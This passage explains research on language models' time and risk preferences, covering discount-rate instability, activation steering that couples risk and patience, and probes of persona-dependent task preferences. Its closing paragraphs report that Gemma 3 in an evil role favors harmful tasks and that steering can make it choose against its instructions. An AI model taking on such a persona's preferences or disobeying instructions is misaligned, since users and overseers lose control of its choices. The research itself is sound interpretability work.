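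Qwen3-4B doesn't pass that test. Without a deadline, it made the same choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options, but with a deadline, its choice depended mostly on that order and hardly at all on the amounts. The researchers describe its time preference as unstable across contexts.

In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) used prompts that led models to give cautious or daring answers, and identified a direction in the activations that ordered the models' choices between lotteries. Pushing a model along this direction towards risk-seeking made it more patient, lowering its implied discount rate, and pushing it towards caution raised the rate. More cautious people, by contrast, tend to be more patient.

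One explanation is that the models treat a later payment as less certain, so a more cautious model takes the money early. Part of a high δ would then express an attitude to risk instead of a preference about time. GPT-4 often mentioned risk in its written reasons, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, "safe" and "soon" may be close together in the models' representations, so that a push towards one is also a push towards the other. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by stating in the prompt that both payments are guaranteed. If the models believed this and were reacting to risk, the push should no longer affect δ.

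Evidence from inside a model also bears on whose preference it shows. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two open-weight models choose between thousands of pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict how strongly each model favored a task. Steering Google's Gemma 3 along the probe's direction could move its chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%.

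They then told Gemma 3 to play an evil character. Its internal score was higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones when it acted as the usual helpful assistant, but the order reversed in the evil role. A comparison probe given only the conversation text didn't reverse, so the score seems to reflect how the current character values a task, not just what the task is about. The direction is still partly independent of the character, because steering along it could also make the model choose against its instructions.

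The characters seem to share some of the same mechanisms. The probe trained on the helpful assistant also partly predicted the evil character's choices, even though the two characters' preferences were slightly opposed. But Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a common preference underlying all the characters. They studied choices between tasks, not between dates, so patience may work differently. If it works the same way, the first two readings differ less than they seem to, because the preference a model shows without a role would belong to the helpful assistant, which is also a character the model learned to play. GPT-4's rates would then describe the survey participant, and the helpful assistant's rates could have been quite different.
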